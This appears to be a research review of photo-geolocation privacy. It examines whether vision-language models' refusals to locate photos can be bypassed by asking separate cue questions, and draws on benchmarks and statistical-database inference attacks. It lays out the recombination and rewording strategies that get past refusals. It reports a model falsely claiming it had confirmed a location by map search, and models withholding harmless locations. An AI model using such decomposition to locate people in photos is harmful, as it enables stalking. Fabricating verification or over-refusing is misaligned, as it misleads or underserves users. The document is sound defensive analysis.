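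The same calculation works for the distance thresholds that researchers commonly use:

| Distance from the true location | Area of the circle (square km) | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 750 km (country level) | 1,770,000 | 6.4 |
| 200 km (region level) | 126,000 | 10.2 |
| 25 km (city level) | 1,960 | 16.2 |
| 1 km (street level) | 3.1 | 25.5 |
| 1,850 feet (California's radius) | 1.0 | 27.2 |

Identifying the correct country therefore gives about a quarter of the information needed for a street-level guess. For the roadside photo, it gives even less than usual because Brazil covers about 8.5 million square kilometers. Narrowing the location to one square kilometer would take another 23 bits.

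These figures are too high for most real photos, because people take far more pictures in towns than in deserts or on ice sheets. If all photos came from 1% of the land, each figure for an area within that 1% would fall by up to 6.6 bits. Most of the information would still have to come from something other than the country.

Asking about more ordinary cues may not help much, because a cue narrows the location only to the extent that its likelihood differs between the remaining candidates. Portuguese on a sign favors Brazil over Argentina, but it is about as common in one Brazilian town as in the next, so it doesn't help separate them. Plate designs, road markings and other cues that follow national rules also stop helping once the person knows the country.

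Natural cues don't follow borders, so they can favor one part of a country over another. A conifer forest, for example, makes southern Brazil more likely than the Amazon. But plants, climate and terrain usually change gradually over hundreds of kilometers, and they tend to change together. Once they have narrowed a country to a region, further answers about them are mostly redundant.

The remaining bits have to come from details that differ from one street to the next and from some record of where those details are. Without a record, a stranger can't place even a unique object. An identifier such as a shop name with a phone number can supply nearly all the missing bits if a directory or map links it to an address. Several ordinary names together can do the same. A chain of stores may have hundreds of branches, but few places have branches of the same three chains side by side.

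*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division between broad and local cues. The study counted the kinds of cue in Gemini-3-Flash's written reasoning about 525 outdoor photos, none of which had famous landmarks or details that directly reveal the location. When the model placed a photo within 1 km, its reasoning mentioned signs in 69.2% of cases, small street fixtures in 65.7% and building architecture in 55.9%. When it placed a photo less precisely, within 200 km, the most common cues were the type of environment (79.7%), plants and climate (75.4% each) and terrain (48.3%).

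The counts have two weaknesses. Shi and colleagues left out the photos that the model placed wrongly, so the counts do not show how often a sign misled it. The model's written reasoning may also differ from what produced its guess, if Hays is right that models justify their decisions afterwards. Still, the pattern is consistent with the split that Zhang and colleagues found between general reasoning and searchable names.

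A model can also name a village when the evidence supports only a country. For one Ukrainian scene in *GeoRC*, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to read part of a town's name in some blurred writing, named a nearby village and said a map search had confirmed it, although it had no access to a map. The expert who explained this scene was certain of the country but said only that the photo was probably from the south, around the city of Dnipro. An unsupported village name adds no information beyond the country and could send someone to the wrong place.

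All of these calculations assume that the person starts with only the photo. Shi and colleagues likewise assume an attacker with no caption, posting history or rough idea of the area, and *Doxing via the Lens* describes this as a baseline risk that extra information would increase. A stalker may already know which town the target lives in. If the town covers 25 square kilometers, finding the right square kilometer takes fewer than 5 bits instead of 27. A detail that identifies only the country may then be irrelevant, while a minor local one, such as a style of street lamp found only in some neighborhoods, could help a great deal.

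## What experiments show about refusals and location accuracy

A person needs to combine separate answers only if the model declines to give the location directly, and in most published tests, the models usually gave it. Wang and colleagues report that leading providers, including OpenAI, have their models decline location requests, but that doesn't tell us how often the models follow this policy or whether they decline for the right photos.

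### Whether models withhold what people would withhold

Yang and colleagues tested this with their VLM-GeoPrivacy benchmark of 1,200 labeled photos. They chose photos with a sensitive element, such as a bystander, a protest or a private home, from more than 100,000 images in older research collections. Their annotators followed written guidelines based partly on data protection and children's privacy law. By default, a model should abstain if a photo shows a child, an unlawful act or a politically sensitive event.

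Two annotators independently labeled 200 photos. Their agreement on the appropriate level of detail was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This high agreement may show that the guidelines were clear more than that the public would make the same judgments.

The researchers then asked models where each photo was taken. Mostly, another model judged whether a reply abstained, gave a country or city, or gave an exact location. Here are the results for five of the 14 models in the study, in percent:

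| Model | Matched the annotators | Too precise | Not precise enough | Gave a location when it should have abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7 | 38.9 | 11.4 | 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3 | 11.5 | 39.2 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5 | 29.5 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5 | 45.6 | 6.9 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 7.1 | 83.5 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched human judgment most often, at 49.7%. Choosing among the three levels at random would match 33.3% of the time. Always giving the exact location would match about 39% of the time, judging from another part of the study in which GPT-5 almost always did so. The best model was therefore only about 11 percentage points better than one that always gives the exact location.

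Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 have almost the same match rate, but when they erred, o3 mostly gave too much detail and Claude mostly gave too little. Claude protected more of the sensitive photos, but it withheld the location of many landmarks and other places that the annotators considered fine to name. GPT-5 gave too precise a location for 47.6% of the photos after one plain question. That figure would probably be lower for an ordinary photo album, because Yang and colleagues chose sensitive photos.

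GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 64.7% of the time when it was given the guidelines and only had to choose the right level of detail from a list, compared with 45.3% when it answered freely. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap inside four smaller open models. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state just before it replied picked the right level for 54% to 59% of photos, while the models' replies matched it for 28% to 47%. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on the annotators' labels, but both results suggest that models often have information about how sensitive a photo is and don't use it when they answer. One of the four models, Qwen3.5-4B, was too precise for 43.6% of the photos, so the problem isn't limited to the 2025 models.

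Follow-up questions made most models more likely to give locations that were too precise. When Yang and colleagues asked for progressively finer locations over several turns, the share of photos for which this happened rose from 38.9% to 60.4% for o3 and from 11.5% to 18.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Judging a model by its first reply can therefore make it look more protective than it is over a whole conversation.

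Refusals also depend on what the user asks for. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 complied with 29.03% of explicit requests for coordinates, but complied more often when the location request was less explicit. GPT-5 also declined many of their requests for coordinates and addresses, although it answered most of the plain questions in Yang and colleagues' test. Refusals therefore vary with the model, the photo and the wording. The commercial models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer releases may respond differently.

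### Photos of people and their homes

VLM-GeoPrivacy reuses existing photos, most of which show people in public. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo and colleagues built DoxBench, a set of 500 photos they took themselves in California. They posed for many of the photos to imitate social media posts without exposing anyone else.

DoxBench has three risk levels. Level 1 photos show an identifiable person away from a private home. Level 2 photos show a private home or the area right beside it, with no identifiable person as the main subject. Level 3 photos show an identifiable person at or right beside a private home. A separate group covers photos with a revealing reflection, such as one in a car's bodywork.

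For comparison, the researchers recruited 268 people online who had less than six months' experience of locating photos and could search the internet. They placed 6.01% of the photos within 564 meters, the radius in California's privacy law. GPT-5 placed 17.40% within that distance with one guess and 22.03% with three. The single set of results for the participants suggests that they gave one address each, in which case the fair comparison is with GPT-5's one-guess score, which is almost three times theirs.

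The Claude models gave a usable address for only about 9% to 41% of the photos, depending on the version and settings. The researchers counted only replies that gave an address in a set format, so not every missing answer was a refusal. Missing answers count as misses in the accuracy figures, so a model that rarely answers scores low even if its answers are good. With one guess, GPT-4o gave an answer for just 13% of the photos, but half of those answers were within 400 meters of the true location.

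The low answer rate may have protected fewer precise locations than it seems to. When Luo and colleagues put the question differently, Claude Sonnet 4 gave addresses for 85% of the photos it had left unanswered, and Claude Opus 4 for 94%. The models placed fewer than 4% of these photos within 564 meters of the true location, compared with about a fifth of the photos they had answered initially. So the photos they left unanswered were mostly ones they could not have placed precisely anyway. They could still find the right area, with a typical error of 21 to 27 km.

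Photos taken at home were harder to locate. With one guess, the models' average precise accuracy was 11 percentage points lower at Level 2 than at Level 1, and about 3 points lower again at Level 3. Wang and colleagues, who later used the same benchmark, dropped the Level 1 photos because they found models very poor at locating them. The two studies' results differ on which photos are easiest to locate, so a ranking from one study may not hold for other models or questions.

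Luo and colleagues also took photos from the two home levels and sorted the clues in three models' explanations when the model had named the right metropolitan area. Building styles, vegetation, license plates and the text on street signs were among the most common. A person could ask about each of these ordinary details separately. The researchers also report that some models located photos more accurately when finding clues was separate from reasoning about them.

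### Which questions models answer well

An answer about a detail is only useful if it is right. Yerramilli, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *GeoChain*, put a fixed sequence of 21 questions to eight general models for each of 2,088 street-level photos. The sequence starts with coarse attributes, such as visible objects and the hemisphere, and ends with the city and its coordinates. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models:

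| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible objects | 92.1 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 82.3 |
| Terrain and environment | 87.4 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 70.7 |
| Culture and infrastructure | 77.9 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 35.0 |
| Named locations, from continent to city | 76.8 | 76.9 | 69.4 | 55.2 |
| Coordinates, within 50 km | 63.5 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 37.6 |

The models were good at identifying what was in a photo but worse at drawing inferences from it. Part of the difference comes from the form of the questions, because a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question about boats but almost never on a pair of coordinates.

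Accuracy fell most sharply over the last four questions, which asked for the language, administrative region, city and coordinates. The result for language is surprising, because a model that can read a sign should usually recognize its language. The answer key may explain this. For facts that apply to a whole city, the researchers used one answer for every photo taken there, so a photo with no readable writing could still have a "correct" language. A low score on that question therefore doesn't show that models misread signs.

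Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score for visible objects, but its coordinates were off by an average of 1,289 km, compared with 490 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that describes a scene well can therefore still be poor at locating it. Its descriptions could be more useful than its location guess to a person with a good guidebook.

Yerramilli and colleagues, however, sent all 21 questions together, with an instruction that identified the task as geolocation, so they did not test separate cue questions. A model could choose a city first and then answer the earlier questions to fit it. The photos come from only 24 cities, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have been in the models' training data.

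In 2026 studies, models still identify broad locations more accurately than precise ones. *GeoAgent* (2026) tests models on still views and as they navigate through a place. The models named the right country for 52.4% to 81.2% of locations but the right city for only 14.3% to 50.1%. People in the same study named the right city 7.1% of the time, so even a model that is weak at identifying cities can do better than an ordinary person.

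*Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 57.50% of photos within 25 km and GPT-5.5 placed 39.42%. Within 500 meters, those figures dropped to 11.10% and 5.31%. In *Mission*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) called the accuracy of general models "often low" in absolute terms. With an added reasoning procedure, they placed 28.7% of photos within 1 km. These studies used different photos, so the numbers can't be read as a trend.

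These experiments also measure what a model can do, which may differ from what a user can get from it. *GeoContext* (2026), which studies how models respond when a user mentions a nearby place, had one set of instructions that let a model abstain and another that required an answer, but it reports results only from the second. A model that would normally refuse could still score well under those conditions.

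### Newer models that did worse

Bellingcat found that a newer model can be worse at locating photos than the one it replaces. Its first trial, in June 2025, used 25 of its investigators' own holiday photos from every continent, some taken in cities and others in remote countryside. The investigators scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific place. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored highest.

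Two months later, Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of the photos, leaving out five it had published in the meantime. According to the account that GIJN republished, GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its slower "Thinking" mode. o4-mini-high had correctly identified a street with skyscrapers in the background, but GPT-5 Thinking placed it in the wrong country. The more expensive GPT-5 Pro did no better on the five difficult photos it was given. Google's AI Mode, a search tool built on a version of Gemini 2.5, now came first.

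One photo showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. In the first trial, most models identified the country correctly, but many gave the location as Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town with a Ferris wheel. Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, so these models had matched the wheel but not its surroundings. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

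The results for GPT-5 in DoxBench and VLM-GeoPrivacy conflict with Bellingcat's. In DoxBench, GPT-5 placed 17.40% of photos within 564 meters with one guess, against 12.05% for o4-mini. In VLM-GeoPrivacy, it placed 28.7% within 1 km, against 22.8%. Bellingcat tested only 20 holiday photos and used the models through a consumer subscription, where the settings may differ from those in a research test, so its trial is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of their ranking.

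Most of the models in Bellingcat's trial invented something at some point, and even the best sometimes named the wrong place with confidence. Someone recombining answers about the beach photo's details could get an accurate description of the wheel and still choose, as the models did, the first Dutch resort known to have one.

### The comparison that nobody seems to have made

None of these experiments tests the effect of recombination on its own. To do so, a study would have to take a model that refuses to locate a photo, collect its answers to separate questions about visual cues, and measure how much those answers improve a person's guess. A brief search found no such study.

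*Where on Earth?* provides the closest substitute for a direct test. It gave four models a photo with one, two or three written clues, and their scores generally rose with the number of clues. People had checked the clues beforehand, and each described something visible without any conclusion about the place. But the models also had the photo, and they were answering a location question. The result therefore shows that accurate clues can help a model that answers, but not how much they would help a person whose model refuses.

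In another part of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated how good an answer every combination of clues could support. This is closer to recombination because the estimates are based on the clues alone. However, they come from a single model, and nobody checked them against people's guesses from the same clues.

A direct test would compare three conditions:

- **Person alone:** someone sees the photo and can use maps and ordinary web search, but no AI model.
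- **Person with cue answers:** someone has the same photo and tools, plus a model's answers to separate cue questions. The model must have declined to locate that photo.
- **Direct question:** a version of the model without location refusals gives its own best guess.

The researchers would assign photos to people at random, and nobody would see the same photo twice. Each person would name the country, city, neighborhood and so on, going as far as they felt able, and say how confident they were in each answer. The researchers would score each geographic level separately.

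The photos would have to be new, so that neither the models nor a web search could find a copy. The photographers and anyone recognizable would have to consent to strangers trying to locate them. Luo and colleagues showed that this is feasible by taking and posing for the photos themselves.

If A, B and C are the shares of correct answers in the three conditions, in that order, the fraction of the withheld accuracy that the person recovers is:

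R = (B − A) / (C − A)

In an invented example, 30% of people name the right country alone, 70% do so with cue answers, and the unrestricted model is right 80% of the time. R is then 40/50, or 0.8, so the refusal has withheld little of what the model could have added. For the city, if 5% of people are right alone, 9% are right with cue answers, and the model is right 45% of the time, R is 4/40, or 0.1, so the refusal has withheld most of it. The same refusal could therefore fail to protect the country but succeed in protecting the city. R can exceed 1 if people with good cue answers do better than the model, and it means little when A and C are almost equal.

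A fourth group should see only the model's refusal. Wang and colleagues found that refusals often describe the visual cues, so the refusal alone could improve a person's guess. Without this group, researchers might attribute an improvement to the cue questions when it came from the refusal.

The study would also need many more guesses at fine levels than at coarse ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in correct countries, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 380 guesses per group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in correct streets would take about 2,300 per group. Both figures assume independent guesses, but guesses about the same photo are not independent, so the study would need more. A small study could therefore detect a rise in correct countries but miss a doubling in correct streets, where a correct guess can do the most harm.

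## What a rule that judges one request at a time can and cannot block

A simple argument suggests that request-level refusals cannot keep a photo's location from someone who asks about its details:

1. The rule sees only the current request.
2. It has to answer ordinary cue questions.
3. Together, the answers determine the location.

If all three statements are true, a person can always infer the location from answers that the rule permits. A rule that considers earlier requests could allow the first few questions and block the one whose answer would reveal too much. A request-level rule has to treat a question about a license plate the same way whether it is the person's first question or their tenth. Glukhov and colleagues point out that even a rule that normally uses the conversation history can't rely on it if the person asks in separate conversations.

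Each of the three statements has exceptions, though, and a provider can use them to protect some photos.

### What a rule can learn from the attached photo

A question about a photo usually comes with the photo, so a request-level rule can be based on what the photo shows, however the question is worded. It could block every question about a picture of a private home, including one about the hedge. Splitting a location request into smaller questions would then not get around the rule, because each would include the same picture.

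Chen and colleagues tested a rule that partly works this way. Before the model replies, a router reads the model's internal state, which reflects both the photo and the question, and chooses one of three levels of detail. A second component then pushes the reply toward that level. Averaged over four small open models, the router chose the same level as human annotators for 61.5% of photos, compared with 44.9% when the researchers prompted the model to choose. Even when they supplied the correct level, 65% to 74% of replies matched it, so some errors came from choosing the wrong level and others from the model not following the right one.

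A rule that sees the photo can resist rewording of the request, but it doesn't do so automatically. In one test, the researchers pressed for a finer location up to four times, sending the same photo each time without any conversation history, so the rule had to judge each request on its own. With the rule in place, the share of replies that were too precise rose from 16.9% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Fitting the router to examples of such requests reduced the share to 33.3%. For Llama-3.2-11B, the share rose only from 28.0% to 32.6% even without this step, and for a third model it fell.

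Every request in these tests asked for a location, so the results don't show whether the router would recognize a private home when the question is about a hedge. General models may not do this unprompted either, since Luo and colleagues found no explicit mechanism for avoiding privacy-related clues in the models they analyzed.

A rule that judges one request at a time can't take the photo into account if the request doesn't include it. Someone may ask, as a general factual question, which countries use white roadside posts with a red rectangle. The request contains no private scene to judge, and it looks the same whether it comes from a road engineer, a GeoGuessr player or a stalker. To block it, the provider would have to stop the model from discussing road equipment with anyone.

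The photo therefore gives more protection when the person needs the model to look at it. Someone can describe a post or a license plate in words and then ask a general question, but would normally have to submit a picture of an unfamiliar tree or script. Even then, the picture may show too little to judge the request by, since a close-up of a leaf looks much the same whether someone took it on a public path or in a private garden.

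### The price of withholding some answers

A provider could refuse to answer some cue questions, accepting a less useful model in return for more privacy. The five-country example shows what it would give up.

Suppose the provider wants the model's answers never to leave anyone more than 70% confident that the photo comes from country A. The language and the plate together give A a probability of 0.80, which is over the limit. The language and the plant give 0.58, and the plate and the plant give 0.61, so both pairs are within the limit. All three answers together give 0.89, which is also over the limit.

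Refusing to identify the plant would not help, because the sign's language and the car's license plate together exceed the limit without it. The rule has to block either the language question or the plate question for everyone who asks about this photo, because judging one request at a time can't reveal who already has the other answer. A translator with no interest in the car may therefore be unable to find out what language the sign is in.

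The rule also has to make the same choice every time. If it sometimes blocked the question about the language and sometimes the one about the plate, a person who asked both more than once could get both answers. A rule that took earlier requests into account could allow whichever question came first and block the other, so the translator and the car enthusiast would each get an answer.

Refusing the plate question also works for photos from the other four countries. Without refusals, country B has a probability of 0.74 when a photo has the language but not the plate, and country C has a probability of 0.72 when it has the plate but not the language. Always refusing the plate question keeps every country's probability at or below 0.62, whatever the answers about the language and the plant.

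The general principle is that a rule must refuse at least one member of every combination of answers that exceeds the limit. Mathematicians call a set of refusals with this property a hitting set. A provider would normally want the smallest one, or the one that costs users least. This table shows how the smallest set changes with the limit on confidence in A:

| Limit | Combinations that exceed it | Fewest answers to refuse |
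|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | All three answers | Any one |
| 0.7 | Language and plate, with or without the plant | Language or plate |
| 0.6 | Any combination that contains the plate and another answer | Plate |
| 0.5 | Every pair | Any two |
| 0.4 | The language alone, the plate alone and every pair | Language and plate |

Real photos often contain more than three useful cues, so the rule has to refuse questions about more of them. If a photo has ten cues and any three together exceed the limit, the rule can permit questions about only two and has to refuse questions about the other eight. More generally, if any k of n cues exceed the limit, it has to refuse questions about n − k + 1 of them. Since the experts in *GeoRC* could place the same scene from different cues, many photos probably contain several combinations that exceed the limit.

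With ten cues, a computer can check all 1,023 possible combinations almost instantly. Finding out how common each cue is in every country is much harder, and the provider also has to guess what the person already believes. Someone who is already 50% confident in A, and divides the rest equally among the other countries, becomes 77% confident after the language answer alone and 74% confident after the plate answer alone. A rule that protects the photo from this person has to refuse both questions, so it would also refuse them for people who started with no idea where the photo was taken.

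A rule that takes the photo into account can refuse fewer questions. A plate answer alone gives A a probability of only 0.42, so the rule could answer plate questions about photos that contain no writing and refuse them when a readable sign is also visible. Refusals would then depend on the photo, so a refusal can reveal something about the photo's contents.

The rule could also allow a less specific answer, such as the name of a language family. Suppose this answer fits 95% of photos from A and B, 80% from C and 40% from D and E. Combined with the full answers about the plate and the plant, it gives A a probability of 0.67. The rule can then allow answers to all three questions within the limit.

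A broader answer helps hide the location only if the model's other answers are equally broad. If the model calls the language "Romance" but then transcribes the sign, the transcription reveals the language. The broader answer is also little more useful to the translator than a refusal.

### Why countries are harder to protect than addresses

The third statement in the argument, that the answers together determine the location, is true more often for a country than for an address. Choosing among 110 equally likely countries takes 6.8 bits, which four unrelated answers worth two bits each would supply. Placing a photo within 1 km takes about 25.5 bits, or 13 such answers, and most photos probably don't contain that many unrelated cues.

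A rule that judges one request at a time has a better chance of catching an identifier, because an identifier can give most of the information needed to locate a photo in one answer. If a photo shows a shop name with a phone number, the rule can detect the number in the photo or in the model's reply without knowing what the person asked before. The rule is more likely to miss clues to the country, which can be spread over several answers that each look harmless.

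*From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,152 street photos from 123 countries. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right country for 92.4% of the photos and the right city for 44.1%. Half of its guesses were within 4.2 km of the true location, so some of the wrong cities were probably neighboring ones. The researchers had removed photos without signs or other clear clues, which made the task easier than it would be with a typical photo album.

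They then masked the visible writing, including signs, shop names and license plates, to see how much the models depended on it. In addition to the street photos, they used pictures that people had uploaded to Google Maps of places in the United States, such as restaurants and hotels:

| Photos and model | Right city, with writing | Right city, without | Median error, with writing | Median error, without |
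|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street photos, o3 | 46.6% | 24.0% | 3.7 km | 186.9 km |
| Street photos, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8% | 21.0% | 2.6 km | 110.6 km |
| US places, o3 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 192.3 km | 248.7 km |
| US places, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9% | 21.4% | 146.3 km | 167.1 km |

Without the writing, a typical guess for a street photo was no longer in the right city but was often still in the right part of the world. The effect was smaller for the US places, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the kind of writing in those photos. Much of it was chain names and common business labels, which do little to identify the city. If people who combine answers depend on writing to the same extent, a rule against answering any question about it could hide the town in many street photos but not the country. It would also stop the model from translating signs.

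A chain name can still help reveal an exact location when it appears with other chain names. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a model used the names of three retail chains visible in one photo to identify a particular shopping district. Each name alone would pass a rule against details unique to one site. Glukhov and colleagues describe a similar failure in data privacy, where organizations removed names from their records but unusual combinations of the remaining attributes could still identify people.

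A rule that judges one request at a time could catch a combination of shop names that reveals the location if the photo is attached and the rule considers all the names in it together. But people can usually read shop names without a model's help and look them up on a map. A refusal hinders only people who need the model to read or interpret an identifying detail, for example because the writing is blurred or in an unfamiliar script.

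Models can also locate some photos precisely without an obvious identifier. After Shi and colleagues excluded photos with such identifiers, GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% of the rest within 1 km of the true location and 66.9% within 200 km. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% within 1 km and 78.9% within 200 km. Each model therefore found the approximate region, but not the location to within 1 km, for about half of these photos.

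When the researchers edited out the revealing details, GPT-5-mini still placed 10.9% of the photos within 1 km of their true location, almost two thirds of the original share. The share placed within 25 km fell only from 48.4% to 44.0%. The effect is much smaller than in Li and colleagues' test, possibly because the most revealing details were already absent from these photos. Editing a photo is different from refusing a question about it, but the result suggests that a rule that catches revealing details one at a time would miss many of the combinations that reveal a location.

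Most people don't need to hide which country a photo was taken in, but a dissident in exile or someone hiding abroad from a violent partner might. A rule designed to catch identifiers would do little to protect them.

### Blocking a location and making it harder to find

A refusal blocks a location if no set of permitted questions would let the person infer it. It only raises the effort if the person can still infer the location but needs more time, knowledge or patience. R in the proposed experiment, the share of the withheld accuracy that a person recovers through cue questions, could help distinguish these cases. If a refusal blocks the location, R should stay near zero however long people have. If it only raises the effort, R might be low for people with five minutes and high for people with an hour.

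Making a photo harder to locate can still be worthwhile. A casual asker might act on an address they are given but wouldn't spend an evening comparing road markings. After a refusal, this person has to realize that the details could reveal the location, choose the useful ones, look up where they occur and notice when an answer is wrong. A refusal may also make a curious asker consider that the person in the photo might not want to be found.

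A brief search found no study of what casual askers do after a model declines to locate a photo. They might give up, rephrase the question or try another model. One provider's refusals will have less effect while other providers' models answer, as most did in the published tests.

The only figures found for the cost of extra effort come from models that do answer location requests. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini directly, it placed 7.6% of photos within 1 km (street level) and 70.7% within 750 km (country level). A more elaborate procedure raised these figures to 17.0% and 78.7%. The additional work cost about $0.12 per photo with GPT-5-mini and $0.17 with Gemini-3-Flash.

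These costs are too low to deter someone who wants to find a particular person. They don't include the time needed to combine the answers about each cue by hand, which may be a greater obstacle for anyone interested in many photos. But that obstacle could shrink if software combines the answers, as it did in Glukhov and colleagues' tests on biology and chemistry questions. A provider that relies on effort to deter people therefore depends on most of them being only casually interested and on the available tools staying inconvenient.

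### Which rules fail, and at what level

A narrower version of the argument against request-level rules still holds. Such a rule fails to stop a person from locating a photo with a given precision and confidence if some combination of the answers it permits is enough to do so. This assumes that the answers are accurate and that the person asks about the right details, can find out where each one occurs, and combines the answers sensibly.

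A rule that declines requests for a photo's location but answers every question about its visual details is likely to fail to hide the country in many outdoor photos that show writing, vehicles or road equipment. It fails to hide the street mainly when a permitted answer contains an identifier, when several ordinary details together match only one place, or when the person asking already knows the area. A rule that also withholds identifiers can protect the address in many photos, but only from people who couldn't have read or interpreted the identifier themselves.

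A request-level rule can prevent people from working out a photo's country by refusing at least one answer from every combination that reveals too much, but then nobody can get those answers. It can also refuse all questions about photos classified as private. This works only if the classification is correct and the person can't get the same information by asking general questions without the photo. The claim about countries is based on calculations and on how well models locate photos on their own, not on a direct test with people.

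## Limits on what leaks through many permitted answers

Database researchers have known since the 1970s that people can combine permitted answers to infer a forbidden one. A statistical database holds confidential records, such as salaries, but answers only questions about groups, such as the total salary of a department. Someone can sometimes infer one person's record from several of these answers. Researchers have exact results about which rules fail to prevent this, and Glukhov and colleagues have built a similar theory for language models. Parts of both apply to questions about a photo.

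### Two permitted totals and one salary

The simplest precaution is to refuse any total that covers too few people. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that this almost never works. In one of their examples, the database of an invented college with 12 employees refuses totals for fewer than two people. It also refuses totals for more than ten, because anyone could otherwise subtract a total for 11 people from the total for all 12 to find the remaining person's value.

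Someone knows that Dodd is a woman and a computer science professor, and wants to find out her salary. They ask for the total salary of all the women, and then for the total of all the women who are not computer science professors:

| Employee | Salary | Counted among all women | Counted among women who are not computer science professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | $25,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Dodd | $15,000 | Yes | No |
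| Flynn | $22,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Irons | $3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Knapp | $25,000 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total the database reports** | | **$90,000** | **$75,000** |

The database gives both totals because they cover five and four people. The totals differ by $15,000. Asking how many people are in each group confirms that this is one person's salary, which must be Dodd's.

Denning and colleagues call the group in the second question a tracker. This one works only for Dodd, but they also describe a general tracker, a single group that works for anyone in the database. Suppose the database has n records and refuses totals for fewer than k people or more than n − k. Any group of between 2k and n − 2k people can then serve as a general tracker. At the college, the seven men are such a group. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, and the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000. These two totals count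 Dodd twice and everyone else once. The men's and women's totals add up to $194,000 for the whole college, and subtracting that leaves Dodd's $15,000.

A general tracker can exist for any minimum group size up to a quarter of the records, and almost all databases have one. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not protect the records.

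A database that reports only salary totals can still reveal one person's salary, because someone can subtract one total from another. Each total is permitted and accurate, so checking either answer alone can't detect the problem. A model that won't name a photo's country but will list the countries that use a certain style of license plate has the same weakness, because someone can compare lists for several visual details and see which countries appear on all of them.

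### Refusals that give the answer away

*Secure Databases* (1979) pointed out that the access controls of the 1970s kept no history of the answers a database had already given. Query auditing adds that history. Before the database answers a query, an auditing program checks whether the new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a protected value, and refuses the query if it would. The database could give either of the two salary totals, but not both. Dwork notes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that this check can require an infeasible amount of computation, and that a refusal can itself disclose something.

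Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* explains the second problem with an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers. Someone asks for their sum, and the program answers 15. They then ask for the largest number, and the program refuses. The largest number must be at least 5. If it were above 5, the program could safely give it, because the person still wouldn't know which of the three it was. If it is exactly 5, all three numbers must be 5, and an answer would reveal them. The refusal therefore reveals that all three are 5.

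This leak occurs because the program uses the secret numbers to decide whether to refuse. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a program that decides using only the earlier questions and answers and the new question, all of which the person already knows. The person could then predict every refusal, so they would learn nothing new from one. But the program has to refuse more often. After giving a sum of 15, it must always withhold the largest number, because the answer might be 5. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead describes a method that works out everything each refusal reveals and uses this, along with the earlier answers, to judge the next question.

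A model can leak information in the same way if it declines only the decisive question about a photo. In the five-country example, suppose the provider wants no country to become more than 75% probable. After the model confirms the language on the sign, the person asks whether the car has the plate design. A yes would make country A 80% probable, so the model would refuse. A no would make country B 74% probable, so the model would answer. A refusal therefore means yes, and the person ends up 80% confident in A anyway.

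If the limit were 70%, both answers would exceed it, so the model would refuse in either case and the refusal would reveal nothing about the plate. A provider that prefers the 75% limit can get the same result by refusing whenever either answer would exceed it. The model would then refuse the plate question for every photo with that language, even when the true answer would have been harmless.

The person asking can see the photo, unlike the records in a database, so a refusal can also reveal which detail to investigate. If a model identifies the language and the plate but declines to name the tree, the person may guess that the tree is the useful clue and show it to a botanist. Refusing every plant question, whatever the photo shows, would avoid giving this hint, but nobody could then use the model to identify plants.

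### Noise, reconstruction and a privacy budget

A database can also protect its records by making its answers slightly inaccurate, but *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed that small errors don't protect the records if people can ask enough questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a database that holds a secret value of 0 or 1 for each of n people, such as whether they have a disease. The attacker already knows enough other facts to tell the people apart, and asks how many people in various groups have a 1. Each answer is off by at most αn, where α is a fraction such as 0.05.

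The first theorem concerns an attacker who asks about every possible group in a database of n people, which takes 2ⁿ questions. If each count is off by at most αn, the attacker can recover the secrets of all but 4αn people. For example, if the counts are off by up to 5% of the size of the database, the attacker can recover at least 80% of the secrets.

The attacker considers every possible list of secrets and discards any that disagrees with a reported count by more than the permitted error. The true list is never discarded. A list with more than 4αn mistakes must have more than 2αn of the same kind, for example a 0 where the truth is 1. The attacker has asked about the group of people those mistakes concern, and the reported count for that group rules the list out. Every remaining list therefore has at most 4αn mistakes.

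Asking about every group is impractical, since even 20 people form more than a million groups. In the second theorem, the number of random questions only has to be proportional to n, and a computer can find a good list efficiently, but the answers must be more accurate, with errors well below √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so an attacker could recover most of the secrets from counts that are off by only a few people. Analysts would like errors this small, because √n is roughly how much a count varies by chance when the database is a random sample of a larger population.

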